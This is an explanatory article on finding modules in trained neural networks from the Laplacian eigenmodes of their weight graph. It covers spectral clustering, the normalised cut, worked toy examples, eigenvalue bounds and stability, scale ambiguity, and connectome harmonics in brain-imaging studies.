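# Finding functional modules in trained neural networks from the eigenmodes of their weight graph, and whether weak links between modules matter

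## What a weight graph is and what its eigenmodes are

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, called neurons, and numbers, called weights, that set how strongly one neuron's output affects another. The network's weight graph has one node for each neuron and one edge for each weight. The graph's eigenmodes are patterns of values over the nodes, determined by the edges alone. Several research teams have computed these eigenmodes to find out whether the weights alone can show which groups of neurons in a trained network work together. Their method draws borders between groups where the total strength of the edges crossing them is low. It treats those edges as close to negligible, so it may discard links that matter.

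A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and its own constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the pixels of a picture, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. A layer is dense if each of its neurons connects to every neuron in the next layer, and a network of dense layers is a multi-layer perceptron. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually, over many examples, to reduce errors. No one assigns roles to the neurons during training, so their roles have to be identified afterwards.

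People who study trained networks hope to find modules because, as Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, someone analysing a modular system can inspect each part separately and then combine the findings. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) share this aim in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, but say that one can interpret modules in isolation only if the interaction between them is minimal. If the network relies heavily on the links between modules to combine their results, someone who ignores those links will not understand the network's computation, even if they understand each module. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with connectome harmonics, the eigenmodes of the brain's wiring graph.

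### From network to graph

To turn a multi-layer perceptron into a graph, Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including input pixels and output units, except neurons that have lost all their weights to pruning (the deletion of small weights). Two nodes share an edge if a non-zero weight connects their neurons, and the strength of the edge is the absolute value of that weight. The adjacency matrix A is a square table of these strengths, where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j. The edges have no direction, so Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ.

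For convolutional networks, which mostly process images, Filan and colleagues use a different kind of node, the channel. Each layer consists of channels, and each channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A two-dimensional slice of the filter (nine numbers, if the filter is three by three) links an input channel to an output channel. The strength of the edge is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. They also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and found similar results. They leave the input layer and the dense layers at the end of the network out of the graph.

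Many of these networks also use batch normalisation between layers, which divides each channel's signal by a running standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. The raw size of a weight therefore no longer shows how much effect the weight has. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this by multiplying the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction does not remove all ambiguity of scale. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halving its outgoing weights changes the graph but not the function the network computes.

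A network of four neurons is enough to illustrate the rest of the method. Inputs a and b feed outputs c and d. The weight from a to c is 2, the weight from b to d is −2, and the weights from a to d and from b to c are both 0.1. Edge strengths in the weight graph are the absolute values of these weights, so the graph has two edges of strength 2 and two of strength 0.1.

### The Laplacian and its eigenmodes

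The degree of a neuron is the total strength of the edges that meet at it, which in the example is 2.1 for all four. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and zeros everywhere else, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − A.

To see what L does, take any pattern f that gives each neuron i a value fᵢ. Multiplying f by L produces, at neuron i, the sum over its neighbours j of Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). The Laplacian thus compares each neuron with its neighbours and counts strong edges more than weak ones. A single number sums up how rough the pattern is over the whole graph:

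fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

It is small when strong edges join nearly equal values, and large when they join very different ones.

An eigenmode is a pattern f that L rescales without changing its shape: Lf = λf. The number λ is its eigenvalue, and for a pattern of length one it equals the roughness just defined. A graph with N nodes has N such modes, all at right angles to one another. They resemble the vibrations of a string. In the lowest note the whole string moves the same way at once, and in higher overtones it splits into more sections, with neighboring sections moving in opposite directions. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) traces this resemblance to the Laplace operator, whose eigenfunctions on a line are the waves of ordinary Fourier analysis and whose counterpart on a graph is the graph Laplacian. In the paper's example,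 a random sensor network, the modes with larger eigenvalues change sign along more of the edges.

The small network has eigenvalues 0, 0.2, 4 and 4.2. The mode at 0 gives all four neurons the same value. In the mode at 0.2, neurons a and c share one value and b and d share its opposite, so only the weak edges join unequal values. In the mode at 4, a and d share one value and b and c share its opposite, so only the strong edges join unequal values. In the mode at 4.2, both inputs share one value and both outputs share its opposite, so every edge joins unequal values. The second-lowest mode therefore groups the neurons into the same two pairs a reader would pick out from the wiring.

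In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) proves that the number of modes with eigenvalue exactly zero equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. Without its crossing weights, the small example network would have two zero eigenvalues. Trained networks seldom split completely, so in practice one looks for eigenvalues near zero. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) apply this approach to networks that learned four independent functions of four separate inputs. They sort the eigenvalues and count those before the largest gap to get the number of modules. Unlike the weight graph, their graph connects neurons within the same layer, with stronger links between neurons whose incoming weights are more similar.

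Neurons differ widely in total edge strength, so most work on trained networks uses a normalised Laplacian, L_norm = D⁻¹L, which divides each row of L by the neuron's degree. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that the two versions hardly differ when all nodes have similar degrees. In the small network they have the same modes, and the eigenvalues of L_norm are 0, 0.095, 1.905 and 2. An eigenvalue of 2 indicates that the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes form two groups with edges only between the groups. The weight graph of any plain layered network is bipartite because its edges run only between odd and even layers.

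Laplacian modes can be computed for any graph with non-negative edge weights, so it matters what the nodes and edges represent. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) computes them inside language models, but its nodes are tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, and its edges come from attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. That graph changes with every input, whereas the weight graph is fixed once training ends.

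### Spectral clustering and the normalised cut

Modes are patterns, and someone who wants modules needs groups. Spectral clustering turns the one into the other. In the version that Filan and colleagues use, the steps are these:

1. Build the adjacency matrix A and from it the normalised Laplacian.
2. Compute the k eigenmodes with the lowest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups wanted.
3. Give each neuron k coordinates, namely its values in those k modes.
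4. Sort the neurons into k groups with k-means, a procedure that places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

The user has to choose k. Filan and colleagues mostly use 12, while Hod and colleagues use 16 for small networks and 32 for large image classifiers. In the small example network, with k = 2, a and c share one pair of coordinates and b and d share another, so k-means puts a and c in one cluster and b and d in the other.

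To judge the groups, Filan and colleagues compute the normalised cut, or n-cut. For groups X₁, …, Xₖ it is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that lead out of group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees of its neurons. The division is there for a reason. A rule that only minimised the strength of the severed edges would often split off a single node and call it a group. In the small network each pair has volume 4.2 and sends out 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/4.2 + 0.2/4.2, or about 0.095.

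Filan and colleagues show that the n-cut divided by k, the number of groups, is a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge-ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, this is the probability that the edge leaves the group. For the small network, it is 1 in 21. Meilă and Shi had earlier proved a related result about a random walker that moves from node to node and is more likely to follow strong edges. For two groups, the n-cut equals the probability of stepping from the first group to the second plus the probability of stepping from the second to the first. Von Luxburg states this theorem for graphs that are not bipartite, but plain layered networks are bipartite. The edge-end result involves a single draw and doesn't need this condition.

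With k = 12, the n-cut lies between 0 and 12. Twelve random groups of equal size would score about 11. Filan and colleagues measured between 10.2 and 10.4 for multi-layer perceptrons with random starting weights, so even in the best grouping the algorithm found, an edge from a group had on average a roughly 86 per cent chance of leading out of it.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which a node can take any value on a scale instead of belonging to a group or not. Von Luxburg notes that there is no guarantee on how close the result comes to the best partition. On a ladder-shaped graph with half its rungs missing, for example, the best balanced cut severs two edges, but the unnormalised algorithm cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs. She attributes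 the method's popularity to its simple linear algebra rather than to especially good solutions.

### Modules, links and modes

Everything so far concerns structural modules, groups of neurons that are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the graph. A functional module is a group that carries out an identifiable part of the task. To show that a group is a functional module, a researcher has to observe activity or remove neurons and see what fails. Golechha and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that cluster weights from methods that cluster neurons by the correlation of their activity, though correlated activity is only a clue to function. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* separates two meanings of "similar function" that don't always coincide. Units may respond similarly to changes in the input, or they may have similar effects on the output.

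Neurons can form a functional module without having strong weights between them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of Llama-3.1-8B in which an edge means that two neurons matter for the same predictions unusually often, counted over ten million prompts. One group in this graph has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after the article "an". Removing the six neurons sharply changed the model's predictions after "an", with a median divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Keeping these six and four neurons that are nearly always active, while removing the other neurons of the same kind in those layers (86,016 in all), gave a median of 0.053. This is strong evidence that the six neurons share a job, and the method did not require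 strong weights between them.

Weak links are also easy to confuse with inter-module links. A weak link is an edge with a small weight, wherever it lies, while an inter-module link is any edge between two modules, whatever its weight. In the small network the two coincide, since both weights between the modules are small, but in a large network they may not. The n-cut depends on total weight, so two groups joined by a fairly strong edge can still have a low n-cut if their internal edges are much stronger in total. Conversely, a thousand edges of weight 0.01 between two groups add up to the same total as five edges of weight 2. Deleting all small weights therefore tests something different from deleting the links between modules, because it removes many links inside modules and leaves some stronger links between modules in place.

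Each neuron has a value in every eigenmode, perhaps large in one and close to zero in another, but k-means places it in exactly one cluster. A neuron with middling values in several modes may well sit between groups, and the clusters don't show this. Not every mode corresponds to a module, either. In an example from von Luxburg, data points form four clumps. The second mode separates clumps 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, the third separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3, and the fourth separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, so the clumps can be identified only by combining the modes.

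### What the graph leaves out

The standard Laplacian requires a symmetric matrix of non-negative numbers, but a neural network's connections have a direction and their weights can be negative. Fitting the network into this form discards both sign and direction. Qian and colleagues drop the sign deliberately, because they want to know whether one neuron receives input from another at all. But a positive weight and a negative one can cancel. If two neurons always have the same output, and a third receives one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, the graph has two edges to the third neuron even though no information reaches it from the pair. Without direction, the graph also can't be used to distinguish a neuron that sends input to a group from one that receives input from it. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies two forms of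 spectral clustering designed for directed and signed graphs.

The weight graph also omits biases, which help determine when a neuron is active. A network can be drawn as a graph without these losses, and researchers who train one network to process the weights of another keep far more information. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) adds to each layer an extra node whose edges hold the biases. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) uses a directed graph with signed weights on the edges and biases on the nodes, designed so that one can recover the original network from it, which is impossible with the weight graph used for eigenmodes.

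The weight graph also leaves out the nonlinear functions. A ReLU neuron whose summed input never rises above zero always outputs zero, but its edges still count at full strength. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, the graph leaves out even more, because the central step of attention multiplies activations with one another and has no weights of its own. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) represents transformers as graphs and gives that step no edges for this reason.

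Hod and colleagues note that they can build the graph without a dataset and without running the network, so the method takes little compute and the result doesn't depend on a choice of test examples. However, an edge from a pixel that is black in every image can count as much as an edge from a pixel in the middle, because a weight measures how strongly a link would pass on a signal, not how often the inputs produce one.

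## What the mathematics says about modes, modules and weak links

In diffusion on a graph, the weak links that spectral clustering cuts can control how fast anything spreads between groups, even with a tiny share of the total weight. A graph of six nodes is small enough to work this out in full.

### Two triangles

Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle and nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another. The six links inside the triangles each have weight 1, and the nine links between the triangles each have weight e, a small number. Every node then has degree 2 + 3e.

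The pattern (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) separates the triangles. At node 1, the Laplacian L = D − A adds up the weighted differences between that node and its neighbours. Nodes 2 and 3 contribute nothing because they have the same value as node 1. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 contribute 2e each, for a total of 6e. By the same calculation, nodes 2 and 3 also give 6e, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 give −6e, so the pattern is an eigenmode with eigenvalue 6e.

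The mode (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) varies inside the first triangle. At node 1, the link to node 2 contributes 2, the link to node 3 contributes 1, and the three cross links contribute e each, so the eigenvalue is 3 + 3e. Three more modes have this eigenvalue: (1, 1, −2, 0, 0, 0) and the two counterparts in the second triangle. The last of the six modes is the constant mode, with eigenvalue 0.

At e = 0.01 the eigenvalues are 0, 0.06 and four copies of 3.03. The cross links account for 0.09 of the total weight of 6.09, or 1.5 per cent.

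The eigenvalues determine how fast heat would spread through the graph. If each node holds some heat, and heat flows along each link at a rate equal to the link's weight times the difference in heat between its ends, then each mode fades independently in proportion to exp(−λt). It falls to 37 per cent of its starting size in a time of 1/λ. Differences inside a triangle take 1/3.03, or 0.33 units of time, to fall that far, while the difference between the triangles takes 1/0.06, or 16.7 units, about fifty times as long.

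Halving e to 0.005 leaves the second mode, and therefore the partition, unchanged, but doubles the diffusion time to 33.3. Removing the cross links makes the diffusion time infinite. Spectral clustering returns the same two groups in all three cases, so the groups alone do not show how much passes between them.

At e = 0.9 the graph is almost uniform, yet its second mode still separates the triangles perfectly, with an eigenvalue of 5.4 against 5.7 for the modes inside them. A clean split in the second mode is therefore not enough to show that the links between the groups are weak, and the eigenvalue has to be considered as well.

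### How much each link counts

A general formula explains why the low eigenvalue depends only on the cross links. It appears in a method for moving radio relays so that a group of robots stays in contact, which del Castillo and Larroca (2026), in *Adjacency-Based Spectral Proxy Control of Mobile Communication Agents*, derive in three steps. Let u be a mode of length one with eigenvalue λ, and let the weight wᵢⱼ of a single link change slightly. First differentiate both sides of Lu = λu with respect to wᵢⱼ. Then multiply from the left by uᵀ, which cancels the terms containing the change in u. Finally write out the four entries of L that the link affects. The result is

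dλ/dwᵢⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ)².

The effect of a link on an eigenvalue thus depends on how much the mode differs between the link's two ends. The link's own weight doesn't appear in the formula.

Scaled to length one, the second mode of the example has the value 1/√6 on each node of one triangle and −1/√6 on each node of the other. So (uᵢ − uⱼ)² is 2/3 for a cross link and 0 for a link inside a triangle. Raising e strengthens nine cross links at once, so the eigenvalue rises 9 × 2/3 = 6 times as fast as e, which agrees with its value of 6e.

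Deleting one cross link of weight 0.01 lowers the eigenvalue from 0.06 to 0.053 and lengthens the diffusion time from 16.7 to 18.8. Deleting the link between nodes 1 and 2, which is a hundred times as strong, leaves the eigenvalue at exactly 0.06. It affects diffusion only inside the triangle, where the slowest-fading difference takes 0.97 units of time to fade instead of 0.33.

In a less symmetrical graph, links inside the modules can also contribute to the eigenvalue of the mode that separates them. Bisquert (2026), in *Making the Graph Laplacian Physical*, joins two triangles by a single bridge of weight 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3 and 3.136, and the second mode is roughly 0.42, 0.42 and 0.39 on one triangle and −0.39, −0.42 and −0.42 on the other. Each link contributes its weight times (uᵢ − uⱼ)² to the eigenvalue, where uᵢ and uⱼ are the mode's values at the link's two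 ends. The values are slightly closer to zero at the ends of the bridge, so some links inside the triangles contribute, but the bridge supplies about 96 per cent of the eigenvalue with 1.6 per cent of the total weight.

The normalised Laplacian divides by the node degrees, which change with every link's weight, so the formula gains a second term, −λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²), with u scaled so that uᵀDu = 1. Strengthening an internal link therefore lowers the eigenvalue a little, because the cross links become a smaller share of the total weight. In the two-triangle graph at e = 0.01, adding a small weight to a cross link still moves the eigenvalue about 67 times as far as adding the same weight to an internal link.

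### Short run and long run

Suppose node 1 starts with 6 units of heat and the other nodes start with none. After 2 units of time, node 1 holds 1.90, nodes 2 and 3 hold 1.88 each, and the nodes of the second triangle hold 0.11 each. The first triangle has almost evened out at 2 per node, the value it would have reached without cross links. After 50 units of time, each node holds 1.05 in the first triangle and 0.95 in the second. Nearly all of this levelling is due to heat flowing through the weak links.

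Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, describe this behaviour in general for systems they call nearly decomposable, whose matrices have blocks along the diagonal and only very small entries elsewhere. Such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes Simon's later summary, in which the components are approximately independent in the short run and depend on one another "in only an aggregate way" in the long run. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the size of the approximation's error to the maximum degree of coupling between the subsystems.

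In the two-triangle graph, the aggregate variable is the average heat of a triangle. The flow between the triangles depends only on the two averages, because all nine cross links are equal. Bisquert tests the idea in a simulated circuit of 1,002 electrical resonators in 42 regions, where links between regions have 3 per cent of the conductance of links inside them. Adding up the equations within each region gives a 42-node circuit that reproduces the regional voltages with an error of 1.4 to 4.6 per cent. The weak links must be included, because without them the 42 nodes would be separate circuits and the smaller model would not reproduce the voltages this accurately.

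Another measure of integration is commute distance, the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one node to another and back. Von Luxburg's formula for it weights each mode by 1/λ. At e = 0.01, the round trip takes about 8 steps between nodes in the same triangle and about 141 between nodes in different triangles. The second mode accounts for 96 per cent of the longer trip.

### From eigenvalues to cuts

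So far the groups were known in advance. In a trained network they aren't, and one would like a guarantee that a low eigenvalue implies a good division. Cheeger's inequality provides one. The expansion of a group is its term in the n-cut, the weight that leaves it divided by its volume. Let ρ(2) be the lowest value one can achieve for the larger of two groups' expansions, over all ways of choosing two groups that don't overlap. In terms of the second eigenvalue λ₂ of the normalised Laplacian, as Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, state it,

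λ₂/2 ≤ ρ(2) ≤ √(2λ₂).

In the two-triangle graph at e = 0.01, λ₂ is 0.06/2.03, or 0.0296, so the inequality bounds ρ(2) between 0.0148 and 0.243. The edges leaving each triangle have a total weight of 0.09, and each triangle has a total degree of 6.09, so its expansion is 0.0148. This equals the lower bound, so no other division of the graph is better. The upper bound is about sixteen times the actual value.

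The upper bound is informative only when λ₂ is below 0.5, because no expansion exceeds 1. A tighter bound is available when a higher eigenvalue is large. *Improved Cheeger's Inequality* (2013) proves that the expansion of the best cut is at most a constant times λ₂/√λ₃, and the constant is the same for every graph. For the triangles, λ₂/√λ₃ is 0.024, close to the true expansion of the best cut.

Lee and colleagues also prove a version for k groups, in which the upper bound is a constant times k²√λₖ. Filan and colleagues mostly use twelve groups, which makes k² 144, so the bound probably guarantees nothing unless the network is close to separating into disconnected groups. A better bound holds when the number of groups is half the number of low eigenvalues. The proofs group nodes by a random geometric procedure, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether k-means has a similar guarantee.

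### Gaps and stability

Two training runs with different random starts produce different weights, so a mode is of little use if small changes in the weights would destroy it. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a mode can move when the weights change. The sine of the angle between the original mode and the changed one is at most the size of the change divided by a gap between eigenvalues, where size means the largest factor by which the matrix of changes can stretch a pattern. In the original theorem, the gap is between eigenvalues from before the change and eigenvalues from after it. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the gaps before the change, but its bound has an extra factor of 2.

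In the two-triangle graph, the constant pattern remains a mode of L whatever the weights are, so the relevant gap is from 0.06 to 3.03, or 2.97. Suppose noise raises one cross link from 0.01 to 0.11. This change to L has size 0.2, so the sine of the angle between the old and new modes is at most 2 × 0.2/2.97, or 0.135, which means an angle of less than 8 degrees. The actual angle is 1.8 degrees. Yet the same noise roughly doubles the eigenvalue, to 0.124, and cuts the diffusion time from 16.7 to 8.1. A wide gap stabilises the partition but not the rate at which the groups exchange heat.

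When two eigenvalues nearly coincide, the bound becomes useless, and a tiny change can turn their modes into mixtures of each other. This does little harm to spectral clustering when both modes are among the k it uses as coordinates, because mixing those modes only rotates the points and leaves the distances between them unchanged. The stability of the clusters therefore depends on the gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next one. Von Luxburg treats a large gap there both as a condition for stable clusters and as a guide to choosing k.

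Theory only partly supports the second use. Lee and colleagues prove that if the 4k-th eigenvalue is much larger than the 2k-th, the graph has k groups of low expansion, with a bound on expansion that doesn't worsen as k grows. This result is weaker than the claim that a gap after the k-th eigenvalue reveals k modules.

Bisquert adds that a gap between eigenvalues suggests how many variables to keep but doesn't show what they represent. In the circuit of 1,002 resonators, the 43rd eigenvalue is 8.08 times the 42nd, which suggests keeping 42 variables. To confirm that the 42 low modes correspond to the 42 regions, Bisquert measures how much of each mode's variation the regional averages reproduce. The average is 99.7 per cent.

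Changing the links inside the regions can widen or narrow this gap. Rewiring all of them while keeping each node's number of links raises the ratio to 10.77. Deleting 30 per cent of them lowers it to 2.26. Reducing the internal conductance of one region to a tenth lowers it to 1.69, although the other 41 regions are as coherent as before. Someone who counted modules by looking for the largest gap could therefore miss those 41 regions because one region is weakly connected inside.

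### Modes that sit on a few nodes

A single weakly linked node can also produce a low eigenvalue. If we attach a seventh node to one corner of the first triangle by a link of weight 0.01, the second mode of L is concentrated almost entirely on the new node and has eigenvalue 0.011. Its value is 1 on the new node, about −0.13 on the first triangle and about −0.2 on the second. The mode that separates the triangles becomes the third, with eigenvalue 0.062. Mathematicians call such concentration on a few nodes localisation. *Perturbation of Fiedler vector* (2023) proves that it always occurs when a node is attached to a connected graph of unit weights by a weak enough link. The new node becomes the peak of the second mode, while the values elsewhere approach a constant.

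The normalised Laplacian avoids this case. The seventh node has only one link, so all of its weight leaves it, and its expansion is 1, the worst possible. But two neurons with a weak link between them and far weaker links to the rest still count as an excellent cluster, because the normalised cut (n-cut) depends only on proportions. Filan and colleagues encountered this in some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, where the n-cut was near zero because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, reasoning that the low values didn't reflect the bulk of the network.

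Link weights can also affect whether modes are localised. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *Vortex-like Patterns in Coupled-Oscillator Networks and Neuronal Networks*, study the Hodge Laplacian, a relative of L that acts on patterns over links instead of nodes. They find localised modes in the brain's wiring graph when they ignore the weights, but none when they include them.

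### Why depth can hide modules

Layered networks have a further problem, because heat travels slowly from the first layer to the last even if no link is weak. A path graph, which is a row of nodes each linked to the next, has no modules. Its second mode is half a cosine wave that rises steadily from one end to the other (*Graphs with Minimum Algebraic Connectivity I*, 2026). A deep network resembles a path with a whole layer of nodes at each position, and its weight graph has similar modes that vary with layer depth.

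An idealised calculation shows when these modes come before the ones that separate modules. Suppose a network has L layers of equal size (L no longer denotes the Laplacian), with the same total weight between each pair of adjacent layers. Two modules, A and B, run through the whole depth, and each takes up half of every layer. Each neuron has equally weighted links to its own module's neurons in the adjacent layers, and a share f of its total weight goes to the other module.

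The normalised Laplacian subtracts from each neuron's value the weighted average of its neighbours' values. The module mode has the value 1 on A and −1 on B. The neighbours of a neuron in A average (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f, so the eigenvalue is 2f. The first layer-depth mode has the value cos(π(m − 1)/(L − 1)) on every neuron in layer m. The average over the two adjacent layers is cos(π/(L − 1)) times the neuron's own value, and the same holds for the end layers, which have only one adjacent layer. The eigenvalue is therefore 1 − cos(π/(L − 1)).

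The module mode comes first only if 2f is the smaller of the two values. The table compares this threshold with the one that would apply if we could minimise the n-cut directly and had to choose between separating the modules and cutting the network in half by depth.

| Layers | First layer-depth eigenvalue | Module mode comes first if f is below | Modules have the lower n-cut if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|
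| 4 | 0.500 | 25% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.191 | 9.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.060 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 17 | 0.019 | 1.0% | 6.3% |

In a 17-layer network, modules that exchange 3 per cent of their weight are very distinct, and separating them gives a lower n-cut than any split by depth. The second mode still splits the network by depth. The threshold for the modules to give the lowest n-cut and the threshold for them to appear in the second mode move apart as depth increases, because the layer-depth eigenvalue falls as the inverse square of the depth, while the n-cut of a split by depth falls only as the inverse of the depth.

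Real networks differ from this model. Their layers have unequal sizes and weights, modules may occupy only some of the layers, and some architectures have connections that skip layers. But one result of Filan and colleagues fits the model well. They split each of 40 trained multi-layer perceptrons with six layers of nodes into two clusters, and compared each network with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The average n-cut was between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks, and none of the 40 had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. A split by depth would explain this, since shuffling within layers leaves the total weight between layers unchanged. In the idealised six-layer network, such a split has an n-cut of 0.4. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, nearly all the trained networks had lower n-cuts than their copies.

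Asking for more clusters helps because it brings in more modes. If f is 10 per cent in the 17-layer network, three layer-depth modes come before the module mode, so the module mode is fifth, counting the constant one. The clusters may then mix layer depth with module membership, with each cluster covering a few adjacent layers of one module. To identify layer-depth modes, one could adapt Bisquert's measure and compute how much of a mode's variation the layer averages reproduce, which is all of it for a pure layer-depth mode. One could also cluster each layer separately, as *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* does, but would then have to match up groups that extend over several layers.

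### What "weak" means in a trained network

The diffusion time of 16.7 has no direct counterpart in a feed-forward network. Heat flows back and forth along the links until every node has the same value, whereas a signal in a feed-forward network travels in one direction, through positive and negative weights and nonlinear functions, and stops at the last layer. Bisquert makes a similar reservation about the resonator circuit, which is linear and has no thresholds or spikes.

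A link's weight doesn't determine its effect. Suppose a neuron receives input from two others, one through a link of weight 1 and the other through a link of weight 0.01. If the first neuron's output is the same for every input to the network, all the variation in the receiving neuron's weighted sum comes through the weak link.

A more basic difficulty is that the weights in a ReLU network have no fixed scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.01 shrinks its output to a hundredth. Multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 then restores the next layer's original input, but the weight graph is different.

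This can move a neuron from one module to another. For example, suppose a hidden neuron with no bias has an incoming link of weight 1 from module A and an outgoing link of weight 0.1 to module B. In the graph, it belongs with A. After the rescaling, the incoming link has weight 0.01 and the outgoing link has weight 10, so the neuron belongs with B, even though its role hasn't changed. Calling one of these links weak and the other strong makes no sense until each neuron's scale is fixed.

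When Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the low eigenvalues, training could have reduced the penalty by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular. To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. This selects one of the infinitely many graphs that describe the same function.

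This rule is a convention, and other rules can give different modules. Under this one, the neuron in the example has an incoming weight of 1.41 and an outgoing weight of 0.07, so it belongs with A. Fixing the outgoing weights instead would swap the two numbers and put the neuron with B. Making the two sides equal would give both links a weight of 0.32 and leave the neuron halfway between the modules. Training with a penalty on squared weights favours equal sides, because they give the lowest penalty for a given function. Extreme scales like the 0.01 and 100 above are therefore unlikely in networks trained that way, but milder differences in scale may remain in other networks.

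The correction for batch normalisation removes only the scale of the raw incoming weights. The learned factor γ and the channel's added constant can still grow together while the next layer's weights shrink to compensate.

One can also take the scale from the data by multiplying each weight by the typical size of the sending neuron's output and dividing it by the typical size of the receiving neuron's summed input. Rescaling a neuron then has no effect on the result. But the method now needs data, and the graph depends on which examples are chosen.

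*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* replaces weights with measures of similarity between neurons in the same layer. The normalised form divides the similarity of two neurons by the square root of the product of each one's similarity to itself, which cancels their scales. This makes comparisons between neurons meaningful, but it no longer measures individual links, so it can't show whether a weak link matters. The grouping also depends on the measure used, since clusters based on responses to inputs had little in common with clusters based on effects on the output.

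## Brain-imaging studies of connectome eigenmodes

Unlike the two-triangle graph, whose two modules are obvious, the brain has no agreed list of modules. Neuroscientists therefore compare the modes of its wiring with something they can measure separately, usually brain activity recorded in a scanner. Some low modes resemble known functional networks more closely than expected by chance, but the resemblance is weak. Low modes can also reconstruct activity maps accurately, but they do about as well when the maps are rotated to the wrong part of the cortex.

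### From a brain scan to a graph

Diffusion MRI measures how water moves in living tissue. In the brain's white matter, which contains the long nerve fibres, water moves more easily along the fibres than across them, so the scan indicates the likely fibre direction at each point. Tractography software starts from many seed points and follows these directions in small steps, tracing paths called streamlines. A streamline whose ends lie near two different parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is evidence of a connection between them. Together, these connections form a graph called the structural connectome. Researchers commonly weight each link by the number of streamlines between the two places it connects.

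Streamlines are estimates that depend on the settings used. Atasoy, Donnelly and Pearson (2016), in *Human brain networks function in connectome-specific harmonic waves*, stop a streamline where the directional signal falls below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, allow no turn sharper than 30 degrees between steps, and require a length of at least 20 millimetres. A diffusion scan cannot show which way signals travel along a fibre, or whether they excite or inhibit the cells at the far end. The brain's graph therefore lacks direction and sign, as does the weight graph of an artificial network. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that forward and backward connections in the brain differ strongly, so modelling activity as diffusion along undirected links is not always accurate.

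Some researchers divide the brain into a few hundred regions and make each region a node. Others use the points of a fine mesh that covers the cortex, and add links between neighbouring points to represent short connections within the grey matter. They then compute the Laplacian, usually the normalised one, and its eigenmodes, which are called connectome harmonics.

The lowest harmonics vary slowly over the whole brain. Preti and Van De Ville (2019), in *Decoupling of brain function from structure reveals regional behavioral specialization in humans*, describe them as variations along the main geometrical axes, such as front to back and left to right. *Decomposing cortical activity through neuronal tracing connectome-eigenmodes in marmosets* (2024) reports similar modes in a graph of 55 cortical areas, built from tracers that show the direction of each connection. The second mode of that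 graph varies from the upper side of the brain to the lower. Such modes are probably the brain's counterpart of layer-depth modes, since any extended piece of tissue would have them, with or without modules.

### Harmonics and resting-state networks

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. When people lie in the scanner without a task, activity in distant regions slowly rises and falls together, and researchers group such regions into resting-state networks. Atasoy and colleagues used seven networks from an earlier study of 1,000 people: the visual, somatomotor, limbic, control, dorsal attention, ventral attention and default mode networks. The default mode network is most active when people attend to their own thoughts instead of an outside task.

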